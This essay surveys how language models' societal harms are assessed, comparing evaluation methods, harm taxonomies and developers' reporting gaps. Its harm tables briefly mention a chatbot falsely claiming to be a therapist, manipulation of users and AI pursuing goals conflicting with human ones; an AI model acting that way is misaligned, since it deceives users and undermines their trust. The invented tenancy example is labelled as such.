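# Assessing the effects of language models on society: which harms are studied and who chooses the questions

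## What it means to assess a language model's effects on society

A general-purpose language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text and that people can use for many purposes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They draft letters, write software, explain medical results and keep people company. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, estimated that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI.

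A language model used by many people may affect work, mental health, politics, equality, privacy and the environment. Societal impact assessment is any systematic attempt to find out how such a model affects people, groups or institutions. In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) found no official standard for how to evaluate these impacts, or even for which ones to evaluate. Without a standard, someone has to choose what to study, and companies, academics, governments and funders make most of those choices. An effect that none of them studies tends to be known only through anecdotes.

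### Why open-ended use makes the job harder

Credit scoring makes a useful contrast with language models. A lender's scoring tool takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant and produces a number. The lender approves or refuses the loan, and the borrower later repays it or doesn't. An auditor with those records can check the tool by arithmetic. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual fairness tests. Demographic parity requires the tool to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Calibration requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. A lender generally can't satisfy all three at once, but it can calculate whether it meets each one.

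A chatbot's fairness is hard to test by counting decisions. If someone asks for help with a covering letter, it isn't clear what the "decision" is or what the correct answer would have been. Anthis and colleagues argue that there are too many combinations of populations, uses and sensitive characteristics for any such test to hold across all of them. Withholding gender or race from the model, a common precaution in lending, also fails, because ordinary text is full of clues to who wrote it. They call a fair general-purpose model intractable, but still think evaluation within a particular context, such as hiring, is worth doing.

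Chatbots also give different answers to the same question. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own product, describes a request for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of teaching and engineering answers shifted with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. Whether a tester reported a bias would therefore have depended on which wording they happened to use.

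A language model's effects also depend on what people build with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, points out that hundreds of applications may depend on one model, so a single fault can spread through all of them. Small changes, including further training on specialised data, can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. So even if an assessment finds no problems in the original model, a housing charity that has built an advice service with it may learn little about that service.

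### The model, its consequences and the evaluator

A base-level evaluation tests the model itself, or measures the resources used to make it, without reference to a particular use. A society-level evaluation studies what happens to people and institutions once the model is in use. Solaiman and colleagues separated the two levels and sorted what can be examined at base level into seven categories. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with bias: measuring skewed associations in a model's outputs is base-level work, while linking them to systemic discrimination takes a society-level study. Similarly, measuring the electricity that a training run consumes is base-level work, while studying how a data centre affects a town that shares its water supply is society-level work. The town example comes from *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation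 of Generative AI Systems* (2023).

Base-level evaluation is far more convenient because a developer can do it before release, in a laboratory, with no human subjects. Solaiman and colleagues warn that tests without context give only narrow insights, but the field has developed around such tests. *CIRCLE* (2026) argues that most evaluation stops at a model's immediate outputs and neglects later effects, such as changes in who makes decisions at work or which skills people keep. *Reality Check* (2025) found no infrastructure or community dedicated to such effects.

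It also matters who does the evaluation. First-party evaluation is done by the model's developer, and third-party evaluation is done by anyone else. Some publications, including *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), put paid contractors in a separate "second-party" class, on the ground that independence means having no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. That is a fair point, and it is always useful to know whether an evaluator has a contract with the developer.

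Developers who assess their own models and outside evaluators need each other. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, says that companies assessing themselves had better access to the relevant material and, at the time, more mature methods. It also warns that they may be more forgiving than outsiders and often don't publish their assessments. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied. But Reuel and colleagues note that only a developer can report with authority on where its training data came from, what its moderators' work involved or what its infrastructure cost.

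### What each method can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It is easy to repeat, and every model gets the same questions. It is harder to establish construct validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

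*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Rankings on different safety tests often agreed only weakly, which could mean that some tests are bad or merely that their makers meant different things by the same word. The second explanation fits less well for BBQ, a widely used question-answering test of bias, because rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

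In red teaming, people or automated systems attack a model to make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it. Finding no failures doesn't show that the risk is low either, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The results depend heavily on which attacks the team thinks to try. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of hostile prompts. They trace the method to military and computer security, where the threat is an enemy, and argue that this origin leads red teams to neglect harms that involve no attacker, such as a model's poor treatment of a dialect. *MonitrLLM* (2026) adds that red teaming may not reveal how failures arise in routine work, or how users correct partly right answers to make them usable.

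Usage analysis is the study of real conversations between people and a model, usually in aggregated form. OpenAI and Anthropic both do it with their own products. Eloundou and colleagues replayed opening messages from ChatGPT conversations under different user names and had a language model compare the replies. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs overall, though the rate passed 2% when an older model wrote stories. Usage analysis provides evidence about what people really ask, which no benchmark does, but the researchers could not determine how the differences in replies affected anyone. Outsiders also cannot rerun the analysis on the same private chats. They can ask users to donate transcripts, but donors choose what to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started from 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots and had 145 left after removing role-play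 and very short exchanges.

Surveys and interviews can cover what the logs leave out, including what people believed and what they did next, but they are poor evidence of whether those beliefs were right. In *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024), more than half of the participants thought chatbots gave more accurate health information than sources such as search engines. This result is evidence that many participants trusted chatbots, not that the chatbots were accurate.

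A randomised trial randomly assigns people to use a model or go without it, then compares the outcomes. It is the best of these methods for showing that the model caused a change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what can go wrong: people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, participants may share what they have learned with one another, or the company may update the model partway through. Many trials also rely on short, artificial tasks that don't resemble real jobs. The guidelines advise treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, people and task. That seems right, but it means that keeping up with products that change every few months would require repeated, expensive trials.

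Labour-market statistics cover whole economies, and researchers can use them without a developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues, working from research published before December 2025, reported no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It is hard to attribute such a fall to language models, because interest rates or a surge in hiring three years earlier can produce the same pattern.

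Finally, incident reports record particular harms after release. They can reveal problems that no tester imagined, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a proposal to pool users' reports so that patterns emerge. But without a measure of how many people use a model, the number of reports doesn't show how common a harm is. That number rises when more people are harmed, but also when more people know where to complain, and people who never learn that a model gave them bad advice won't report it. Bengio and colleagues found incident reporting so sparse that it is hard to judge whether companies' safety practices work.

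### An invented example: tenancy advice

Suppose that a chatbot gives worse advice on tenancy law to people who write in non-standard English, and that four teams investigate it. The case and its numbers are invented, but Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Hofmann and others in which language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English.

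| Method | What the team counts | Standard English | Non-standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Correct answers to 200 matched questions | 90% | 85% |
| Usage analysis | Adequate answers in 10,000 real chats | 80% | 61% |
| Survey | Users who found the advice helpful, 500 per group | 78% | 82% |
| Trial | Tenants who took the right step in time, with the chatbot | 75% | 60% |
| Trial | The same, with a printed guide instead | 55% | 50% |

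The benchmark team writes each question twice, changing only the spelling and grammar, and finds a 5-point gap in the share of adequate answers. The usage team finds a 19-point gap in actual chats, and both figures are correct. Of the 8,000 chats in standard English, 6,000 concern deposits (90% answered adequately) and 2,000 concern evictions (50%). Of the 2,000 chats in non-standard English, 800 concern deposits (85%) and 1,200 concern evictions (45%). The gap within each topic is 5 points, as in the benchmark. The other 14 points arise because a larger share of the chats in non-standard English concern evictions, which the chatbot handles worse. The 5-point gap shows how differently the model treats the same question when only the spelling and grammar change, while the 19-point gap is the one to use when studying which tenants get bad advice.

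The survey results suggest the opposite, perhaps because the tenants who write in non-standard English had nowhere else to turn and were grateful for an answer. They don't know that the chatbot left out a deadline.

The trial team recruits 800 tenants, 400 from each group, and gives half of each group the chatbot. With the chatbot, the share who act correctly and in time rises by 20 points among writers of standard English and by 10 among the rest, so the gap between the groups appears to widen from 5 points to 15. A company could truthfully announce that its product helps disadvantaged tenants, and a critic could reply that it increases inequality. The critic's evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference in gains is about 13 points either way. The result might change with 100 more or fewer people, and halving the margin would take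 roughly four times as many tenants.

Another team that copied OpenAI's method of swapping users' names could easily miss the harm, because it depends on how people write. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their OpenAI study.

### Where someone decides which questions count

A research agenda consists of the questions that receive staff, data and permission to publish. In the tenancy example, choosing different methods was enough for the teams to reach different conclusions, without anyone falsifying anything. The choice of method is one of several decisions that shape an agenda.

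Assessing a language model's effects on society starts with a harm taxonomy, a classified list of the ways in which a model may do harm. Research on a harm missing from the list is unlikely to be funded. Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other bodies' work. They therefore dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Legislators draw up lists too. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks specific to those models. The public occasionally has a say through a public input process, a structured exercise in which people propose, discuss or vote on how AI should behave or what researchers should study.

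Next, someone decides how to measure the harm. Emotional reliance, for example, means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company to the detriment of one's wellbeing or relationships. Hours of use, a questionnaire on loneliness and interviews with the user's family would each identify different people as reliant. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to set such measurement rules from the chance to contribute material under rules set by others. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models.

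The developer holds users' conversations with the model and decides who may see them. Funders decide which proposals go ahead. A company that donates computing credits to outside researchers can usually withdraw them, so Adan and colleagues count them as giving the evaluator only partial control.

Someone must then permit publication. Developers usually report a model's tests and known risks in a system card (or model card), which they publish with the model, and they decide what goes in it. Two industry associations told NTIA that companies may examine themselves less thoroughly if they must publish their self-assessments. A published result may still change nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees reported that evaluations don't always affect company practice or decisions to release a model.

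The people who draw up the list of harms, choose the measure and pay for the work are often the same, or at least answer to one another, so it makes sense to ask about them together. The four questions to ask about any case are who chose the question, who held the data, who could stop publication and what changed afterwards.

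## How lists of harms are drawn up

In December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, the Google-owned AI company DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which lists 21 ways language models might do harm. The paper sorts these risks into six areas, and later lists have borrowed heavily from this arrangement.

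All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, though three also had a university affiliation. They worked on the list from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. DeepMind released it alongside its own language model, Gopher, so the company was listing the dangers of a technology it was also building.

The authors collected possible risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender studies, as well as from news stories and reports by civil society groups. They added others from their own experience. According to *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter version for an academic conference, DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held workshops to spot existing problems and foresee new ones, then reviewed the literature to check for risks they had missed. Most of the material was already public, so they didn't need access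 to anyone's conversations. DeepMind employed every author and could presumably have stopped them from publishing the list.

| Area and number of risks in 2021 | Example | Status in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4) | A chatbot defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children | All observed |
| Information hazards (3) | A model repeats a private person's phone number from its training data | Leaks observed; correct guesses about private traits anticipated |
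| Misinformation (3) | A user with a sudden headache and double vision, possible signs of an aneurysm, reads that it is probably a hangover | Observed |
| Malicious uses (4) | A fraudster has a model pose as a relative to get someone's bank details | Disinformation observed; scams, malicious code and surveillance anticipated |
| Human-computer interaction (3) | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist | Gender and ethnic stereotypes observed; overreliance and manipulation anticipated |
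| Automation, access and environment (4) | Customer-service staff lose their jobs or end up checking a model's replies | Environmental cost observed; effects on jobs, creative work and access anticipated |

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) labels each risk as observed or anticipated. An observed risk is one for which there is already evidence in language models. An anticipated risk hasn't appeared yet but is considered likely enough to deserve attention. "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (2022) moves the anticipated risks into separate subsections and describes them in less detail.

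The authors drew the boundary between observed and anticipated harms inconsistently. They classed cheap disinformation as anticipated in 2021 and as observed in 2022, but both versions cite the same student, who wrote convincing fake news with OpenAI's GPT-3. They moved unequal access to the technology from observed to anticipated. The 2022 evidence for gender stereotypes included a study of five South Korean voice assistants, although the authors had said a year earlier that most such products didn't yet run on language models. These inconsistencies are forgivable in a first attempt, but a funder could easily have read "anticipated" as "less urgent", and the anticipated group included job losses and overreliance.

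The authors also restricted the list to the risks of operating a model, which excluded the working conditions of data labellers, the hardware supply chain and most of the environmental impact of training. They left out benefits, models that handle images, risks tied to one application, and anything that depended on capabilities several years away. DeepMind (2021) announced the result as a "comprehensive classification", though the authors called it "merely a starting point".

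### Later lists

DeepMind's team had asked what might go wrong. Solaiman and colleagues instead asked what could be evaluated, and kept to harms that people had already documented or that followed directly from current methods. Thirty experts from companies, universities, civil society and government attended two workshops, the first to set the categories and the second to judge whether evaluation was feasible. Another 30 researchers took part in a conference session in 2023. Workshop participants could choose whether to put their names to the paper.

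Their seven base-level categories are:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- data and content moderation labour

DeepMind's list had no separate entries for financial costs or moderation labour. The five broader headings at the level of society are trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Each base-level category comes with advice on what to measure and an explanation of where existing measures fail.

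DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, returned to the subject in October 2023 with *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Six of its 13 authors had worked on the 2021 list. The paper keeps a six-area taxonomy, with some regrouping, and adds three layers at which an evaluator can study any harm in it. For misinformation, a tester at the capability layer counts a model's false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers find out whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is reading and how clearly the product labels AI-generated text. At the systemic impact layer, they might study public trust in the news. Solaiman's society level covers the last two layers, so DeepMind's version makes it easier to separate harm to a user from harm to an institution.

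The authors then collected every relevant evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of, and sorted them by harm, layer and type of output. Most evaluations were at the capability layer. Coverage was especially thin for information and safety harms, human autonomy harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Representation harms, which include stereotyping, had the most evaluations, but there were still large gaps. Of these 83 evaluations, 60 covered only text, and about one in six tested for links between binary gender and occupation.

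By this time there were dozens of competing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, merged them into one database. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. To build the domains, the team adapted the 2022 DeepMind taxonomy until it could fit the other lists. The six original areas are still recognisable, and a seventh covers failures of the AI system itself, such as pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

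That seventh domain and the one for socioeconomic and environmental harm each appear in more than 75% of the documents. Among the subdomains, risks from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the documents, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. About 62% of the risks arise after a system's release and 13% before it. The rest span both periods or have no stated time.

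### Two harms followed through the lists

Data labellers write, sort and rate the material that developers use to train models. Moderators screen out abuse, and some of them spend long periods looking at graphic violence or the sexual abuse of children. Weidinger and colleagues excluded labellers' working conditions from both the 2021 and 2022 versions of their list of harms, and referred readers to earlier work by Gray and Suri on "ghost workers". A developer who used either version as a checklist would have found nothing on it about labellers.

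Solaiman and colleagues gave this labour its own category and explained how to assess it. A developer can document who the workers were, what instructions and pay they received, how much traumatic material they saw in a session and whether they had psychological support. An outsider can compare the conditions with published standards, such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles. Solaiman and colleagues say this seldom happens because developers contract the work out and publish little about it, and because people in insecure jobs may be unable to document bad treatment. Because the category existed, Reuel and colleagues could later count how often developers reported on it.

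The 2023 DeepMind taxonomy lists exploitative data sourcing as a socioeconomic harm, cites a real case of labellers exposed to toxic material, and suggests surveys or interviews with the workers. The MIT repository has no subdomain for this labour. The nearest is "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", whose description covers automated jobs and exploitative dependence between workers and employers. Slattery and colleagues recommend the repository's 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. A team that followed this advice could study how its product affects call-centre staff but overlook the workers who labelled the data.

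Emotional reliance had a different problem, because the lists covered it under a broader heading. In 2021 it fell within "overreliance or unsafe use", illustrated by the chatbot that poses as a therapist. There, Weidinger and colleagues mostly describe users who think the chatbot is more capable than it is, then get poor help or feel let down. They discuss excessive use and lower wellbeing under manipulation, by analogy with systems that recommend online videos. In 2022 they named psychotherapy chatbots as an example of the specific applications they were leaving out.

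Under the heading "Overreliance on Outputs", Solaiman and colleagues mention that chatbots can arouse strong emotions and even encourage self-harm. For text, however, they suggest testing whether a model declines to answer questions that contain a false premise or refer to something that doesn't exist. This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot invents things, but a perfectly accurate chatbot would pass it even if a lonely user talked to it for six hours a day and stopped seeing friends.

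The wording improved in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which defines overreliance as becoming "emotionally or materially dependent on the model". However, the example beside the definition is a decline in critical thinking, which is a different harm. The paper also notes that social isolation might appear only after frequent use, so studying it would mean following users over time. The MIT repository puts emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships and weaker social ties in the same subdomain as trusting an AI system in a medical emergency. If a company says it has tested for overreliance, a reader can't tell which of these harms it means.

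Whether anyone measures a harm depends on more than whether a list includes it or how the list words it. Research can come before a category, as when Gray and Suri wrote about labellers in 2019, before any of these lists existed. Nor is a category enough to produce research. Overreliance and manipulation had been on DeepMind's list since 2021, but two years later the company's researchers still found few evaluations of the area that contained them. A category does give someone working through a checklist a reason to look, and it helps outsiders point out what is missing when the developer has nothing to report.

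There is better evidence that early tests influence later ones. In 2018, researchers published Winogender and WinoBias, two tests of whether language software associates gender with occupation when it resolves pronouns. Developers came to use them as general tests of "bias" in language models, and evaluators of image generators then adopted the same narrow measure. In 2023, DeepMind researchers called this a "sticking effect". If the first widely used test of emotional reliance measures hours of use, later tests may well do the same.

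### The case for expert lists, and the objections

A broad list helps developers notice when fixing one problem causes another. For example, filters that remove toxic language wrongly flag a disproportionate amount of text from marginalised groups, so the model may serve those groups worse. A team responsible only for toxicity could count such a filter as a success.

Shared definitions also help. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two organisations could therefore both promise to protect privacy but do entirely different work.

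The 2021 list also has a decent record of foresight, although anyone who lists 21 risks without ranking them will be right about some. It included impersonation scams, damage to creative workers' livelihoods and the manipulation of users, and by October 2023 DeepMind's researchers could cite a real case of each. The real cases in 2023 also included fake images of people made without their consent, which the list missed because its scope excluded models that handle images.

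The most common objection concerns who writes the lists. Everyone who wrote the DeepMind taxonomies worked for one company. Solaiman's group was far more varied, but all the institutions named on its paper are in North America or Europe, except one in Abu Dhabi. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that weren't in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. A framework available only in Chinese or Portuguese therefore can't affect the repository's percentages, however many people use it.

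Some harms are hard to notice from outside the society where they occur. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of caste, which is a basis for discrimination in India but not in most other places. They concede that no research team can know every relevant stereotype and that some may be found only through fieldwork, such as a study of predictive policing in New Delhi. Solaiman and colleagues note that bias tests centre on the protected groups set out in United States and United Nations guidelines.

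The authors did read widely, and there is little sign that DeepMind's staff were protecting their employer's model. The 2022 version by Weidinger and colleagues quotes the company's own finding that it was "straightforward" to make Gopher produce toxic statements. The scope rule is more troubling because, whatever the reason for it, it excluded labellers' conditions and the supply chain, which concern how a company treats people and what it buys. Reading other people's work brings in their concerns, but DeepMind's staff still decided which ones to keep.

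Wider participation would help. DeepMind's 2023 paper says that choosing a harm to evaluate is a judgement about what matters, and that such judgements should ideally come from inclusive public processes. It also warns that taking part takes time and that, for some communities, being included in an evaluation means being watched. A community may reasonably prefer to stay out, in which case its absence from the data isn't an oversight to correct.

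Another complaint is that most lists don't say which harms are likely or severe. The MIT repository records neither. The frequency of a domain shouldn't be taken as a measure of its importance, because the people who write lists read one another's work. Weidinger and colleagues' list drew on earlier warnings such as the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy combined it with Solaiman's and others. A domain that appears in three-quarters of the 74 documents, or about 55, therefore reflects a good deal fewer than 55 independent opinions. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks into the same categories.

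Slattery and colleagues agree that someone should assess likelihood and severity, but say that this was beyond a review of existing lists. Another reason to leave risks unranked is that a ranking based on today's evidence would favour harms that researchers already measure, and push harms to labellers and lonely users further down. I find this argument persuasive for a first list, but less so for a company deciding how to spend its testing budget, because it will have to rank the harms anyway and may do so without telling anyone.

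Leaving out benefits is easier to defend, because a list of things to inspect doesn't need to include what works well. Weidinger and colleagues say that judging a model overall would require a separate study of its benefits. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the list to decide whether to release a model. For example, Weidinger and colleagues discuss how a model that imitates writers without infringing copyright may reduce the writers' income while giving more people access to educational material, but their taxonomy includes only the loss of income.

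Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way to deal with the vagueness that caused so much trouble for emotional reliance. They treat the evaluation of generative AI as a social science measurement problem and separate four levels: the broad concept, with all the meanings people attach to it; an explicit definition; the instrument, such as a questionnaire or a benchmark; and the resulting measurements. An entry like "overreliance" is a broad concept, and evaluators who go straight from it to a benchmark have chosen a definition without discussing it.

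Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the levels would let people with different perspectives join the debate about concepts. A person can have a view on whether talking to a chatbot every night is a harm, a comfort or both without knowing how to build a benchmark. A widower who does it and a psychologist who treats people like him might disagree, and it would be useful to hear from both before writing the questionnaire.

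## Which harms are measured and reported

Reuel and colleagues used Solaiman's seven base-level categories to measure gaps in published evaluations. They searched for evaluations in each category and scored how much detail each one gave. The final version of their study, for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. The models come from more than 50 developers. The data end in October 2025.

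The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, whose members study how people evaluate AI. Irene Solaiman, lead author of the paper that proposed the categories, was one of its advisers. The researchers used public documents, so they didn't need a company's permission to collect the data or publish the results. Several work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which release models, so the study includes scores for their own employers.

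Each document received a score from 0 to 3 in each category. The table applies the scoring rules to bias, with invented examples.

| Score | What the document contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only a generic reference | The report never mentions bias |
| 1 | A vague mention of an evaluation | "We check our model for bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 85% on BBQ" |
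| 3 | Enough detail to understand or repeat the evaluation | The BBQ score, with the version of the test, the prompts, the scoring rule and the test's known limits |

The rules for environmental and financial costs were looser. A developer could earn a 1 by only naming its chips or saying how long training took, because readers could use those facts to estimate the cost. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. Two people independently assigned 390 of the scores, agreeing exactly on 85% and to within one point on 96%.

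### What developers left out

Half of the release reports contained something about sensitive content, such as toxic or culturally offensive output. Only 15 of the 186 (8%) contained anything about the people who label data and moderate content. In the table, each third-party entry is one outside evaluation of one model in one category.

| Category | Release reports scoring above 0 | Third-party entries |
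|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Third-party evaluations did a lot to make up for developers' lack of reporting on bias, but Reuel and colleagues found none on moderation labour. Their search covered only leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers from 2024 onwards, so it would have excluded a journalist's investigation of a labelling contractor or Gray and Suri's 2019 book on ghost workers.

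The next table gives the average scores of eight developers, rounded to one decimal place.

| Developer (releases) | Overall | Environment | Labour | Financial cost | Privacy | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (15) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Meta (8) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Cohere (6) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
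| DeepSeek (5) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI (17) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic (9) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Alibaba (10) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Google scored highest in the study, but its average was only slightly above the score for a vague mention. xAI scored 0 in every category for each of its three releases. Meta's overall score comes largely from its reporting of emissions. Anthropic, which presents itself as devoted to safety, reported nothing at release about environmental impacts or labour for any of its nine models. The company scores are averages over several years, so a company that used to report a lot may still score well even if it now reports less.

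### Developers and outsiders compared

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. They also report 0.77 for academic developers alone, which seems to be a coincidence, since academics account for only eight of the 186 releases. Companies account for 155 and averaged 0.56, and all 186 release reports together also average about 0.56. The overall developer average of 0.77 matches the published counts if it includes roughly 200 further scores from evaluations that developers published after release, which tended to be more detailed.

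The comparison also handles omissions differently for developers and third parties. A developer's report that doesn't mention privacy scores 0 for privacy, while an academic paper on bias that doesn't mention privacy gets no privacy score. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for each harm by name, so nearly every paper they found covered the harm they had searched for.

A fairer comparison would leave out the developers' zeros. By a rough calculation from the published figures, developers averaged about 1.7 in the categories where they reported anything at release. That is still well below the outsiders' 2.64, but the gap is about half what it was with the zeros included. Developers usually report nothing, and when they do report something, they give less detail than outsiders.

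Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the type of document, since a peer-reviewed paper has to explain its method to get published and a system card doesn't. Sensitive content also makes up about half of the third-party entries, so it dominates their average. Third parties scored only about 1 on financial costs because they can't see a developer's accounts.

The paper's statistical model has the same weakness. It includes the developers' zero scores, so its estimates mix how often developers report with how well they do it. After adjusting for each developer's country, type of organisation and openness, the model estimates that the odds of a higher score were between 9 and roughly 100 times lower for first-party reports, depending on the category.

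Reuel and colleagues left out society-level studies because these depend on how people use a model. That limit is reasonable for a study of release reports, but a developer who surveyed lonely users or measured effects on jobs would get no credit. The study also excluded from its numbers joint evaluations with outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, because most of these concern dangers such as biological weapons. A company with a low score may therefore still have done a lot of safety testing.

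The scale measures how much detail a developer reports, not how good the evaluation was. A developer gets a 3 for carefully documenting a poor test of bias, but a 2 for running an excellent test and publishing only the headline result. Desai and colleagues' doubts about what BBQ accuracy measures would not change either score.

Outsiders' work makes up a minority of the evaluations cited in system cards, the documents that customers are most likely to read. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 cards and classes 68% as internal.

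### Whether reporting has declined

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers now report less about bias and the environment than they used to. They show quarterly averages, but some quarters contain very few models. The last quarter of 2021, when environmental reporting scored the maximum of 3, contains two. The average for bias reporting fell to about 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose back to about 1.1 in the third, which contains 11 models.

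Yearly averages vary less than the quarterly ones. The average environmental score fell from about 1.6 in 2022 to about 0.6 in both 2023 and 2024, then to about 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The average score for bias reporting fell less, from about 0.9 in 2023 to about 0.6 in both 2024 and 2025.

Part of either fall could come from a change in which companies were releasing models. If several companies that have never reported emissions enter the market, the average drops even though nobody has changed their practice. Following one company is therefore more informative. Meta scored 3 for bias with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but 1, 0, 0 and 1 with the next four releases in the study, so its own practice did change. On the environment, the same seven releases all scored 3 except Llama 3, so Meta did not contribute to the general decline there.

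Missing results are sometimes published later. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any report and published fairness results a year and a half later. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared between six months and a year and a half after release. Late results are better than none, but by then many customers have already chosen a model and built something with it.

Published information about a particular model is scattered across papers, blog posts and leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of evaluation reporting that some of the same researchers have since built. Readers can flag wrong or missing numbers in it. The collection should make gaps in reporting easier to see, but it depends on someone publishing the results.

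### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people, all anonymous, in September and October 2025 to find out why so much was missing. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

One company employee said that bias received reasonable consideration but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

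Concern about reputation can also lead companies to test their models. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic output because their risk managers understand it, whereas unequal performance is less obvious to them. A chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses the company in a way that slightly worse answers in Swahili generally don't. An employee of a start-up added that sensitive content had become easier to measure because more people had worked on it. These reasons partly explain why sensitive content is the category with the most reports.

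The company employee who talked about downplaying bias also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said the motives included legal compliance and wanting to know what risks a company was taking on.

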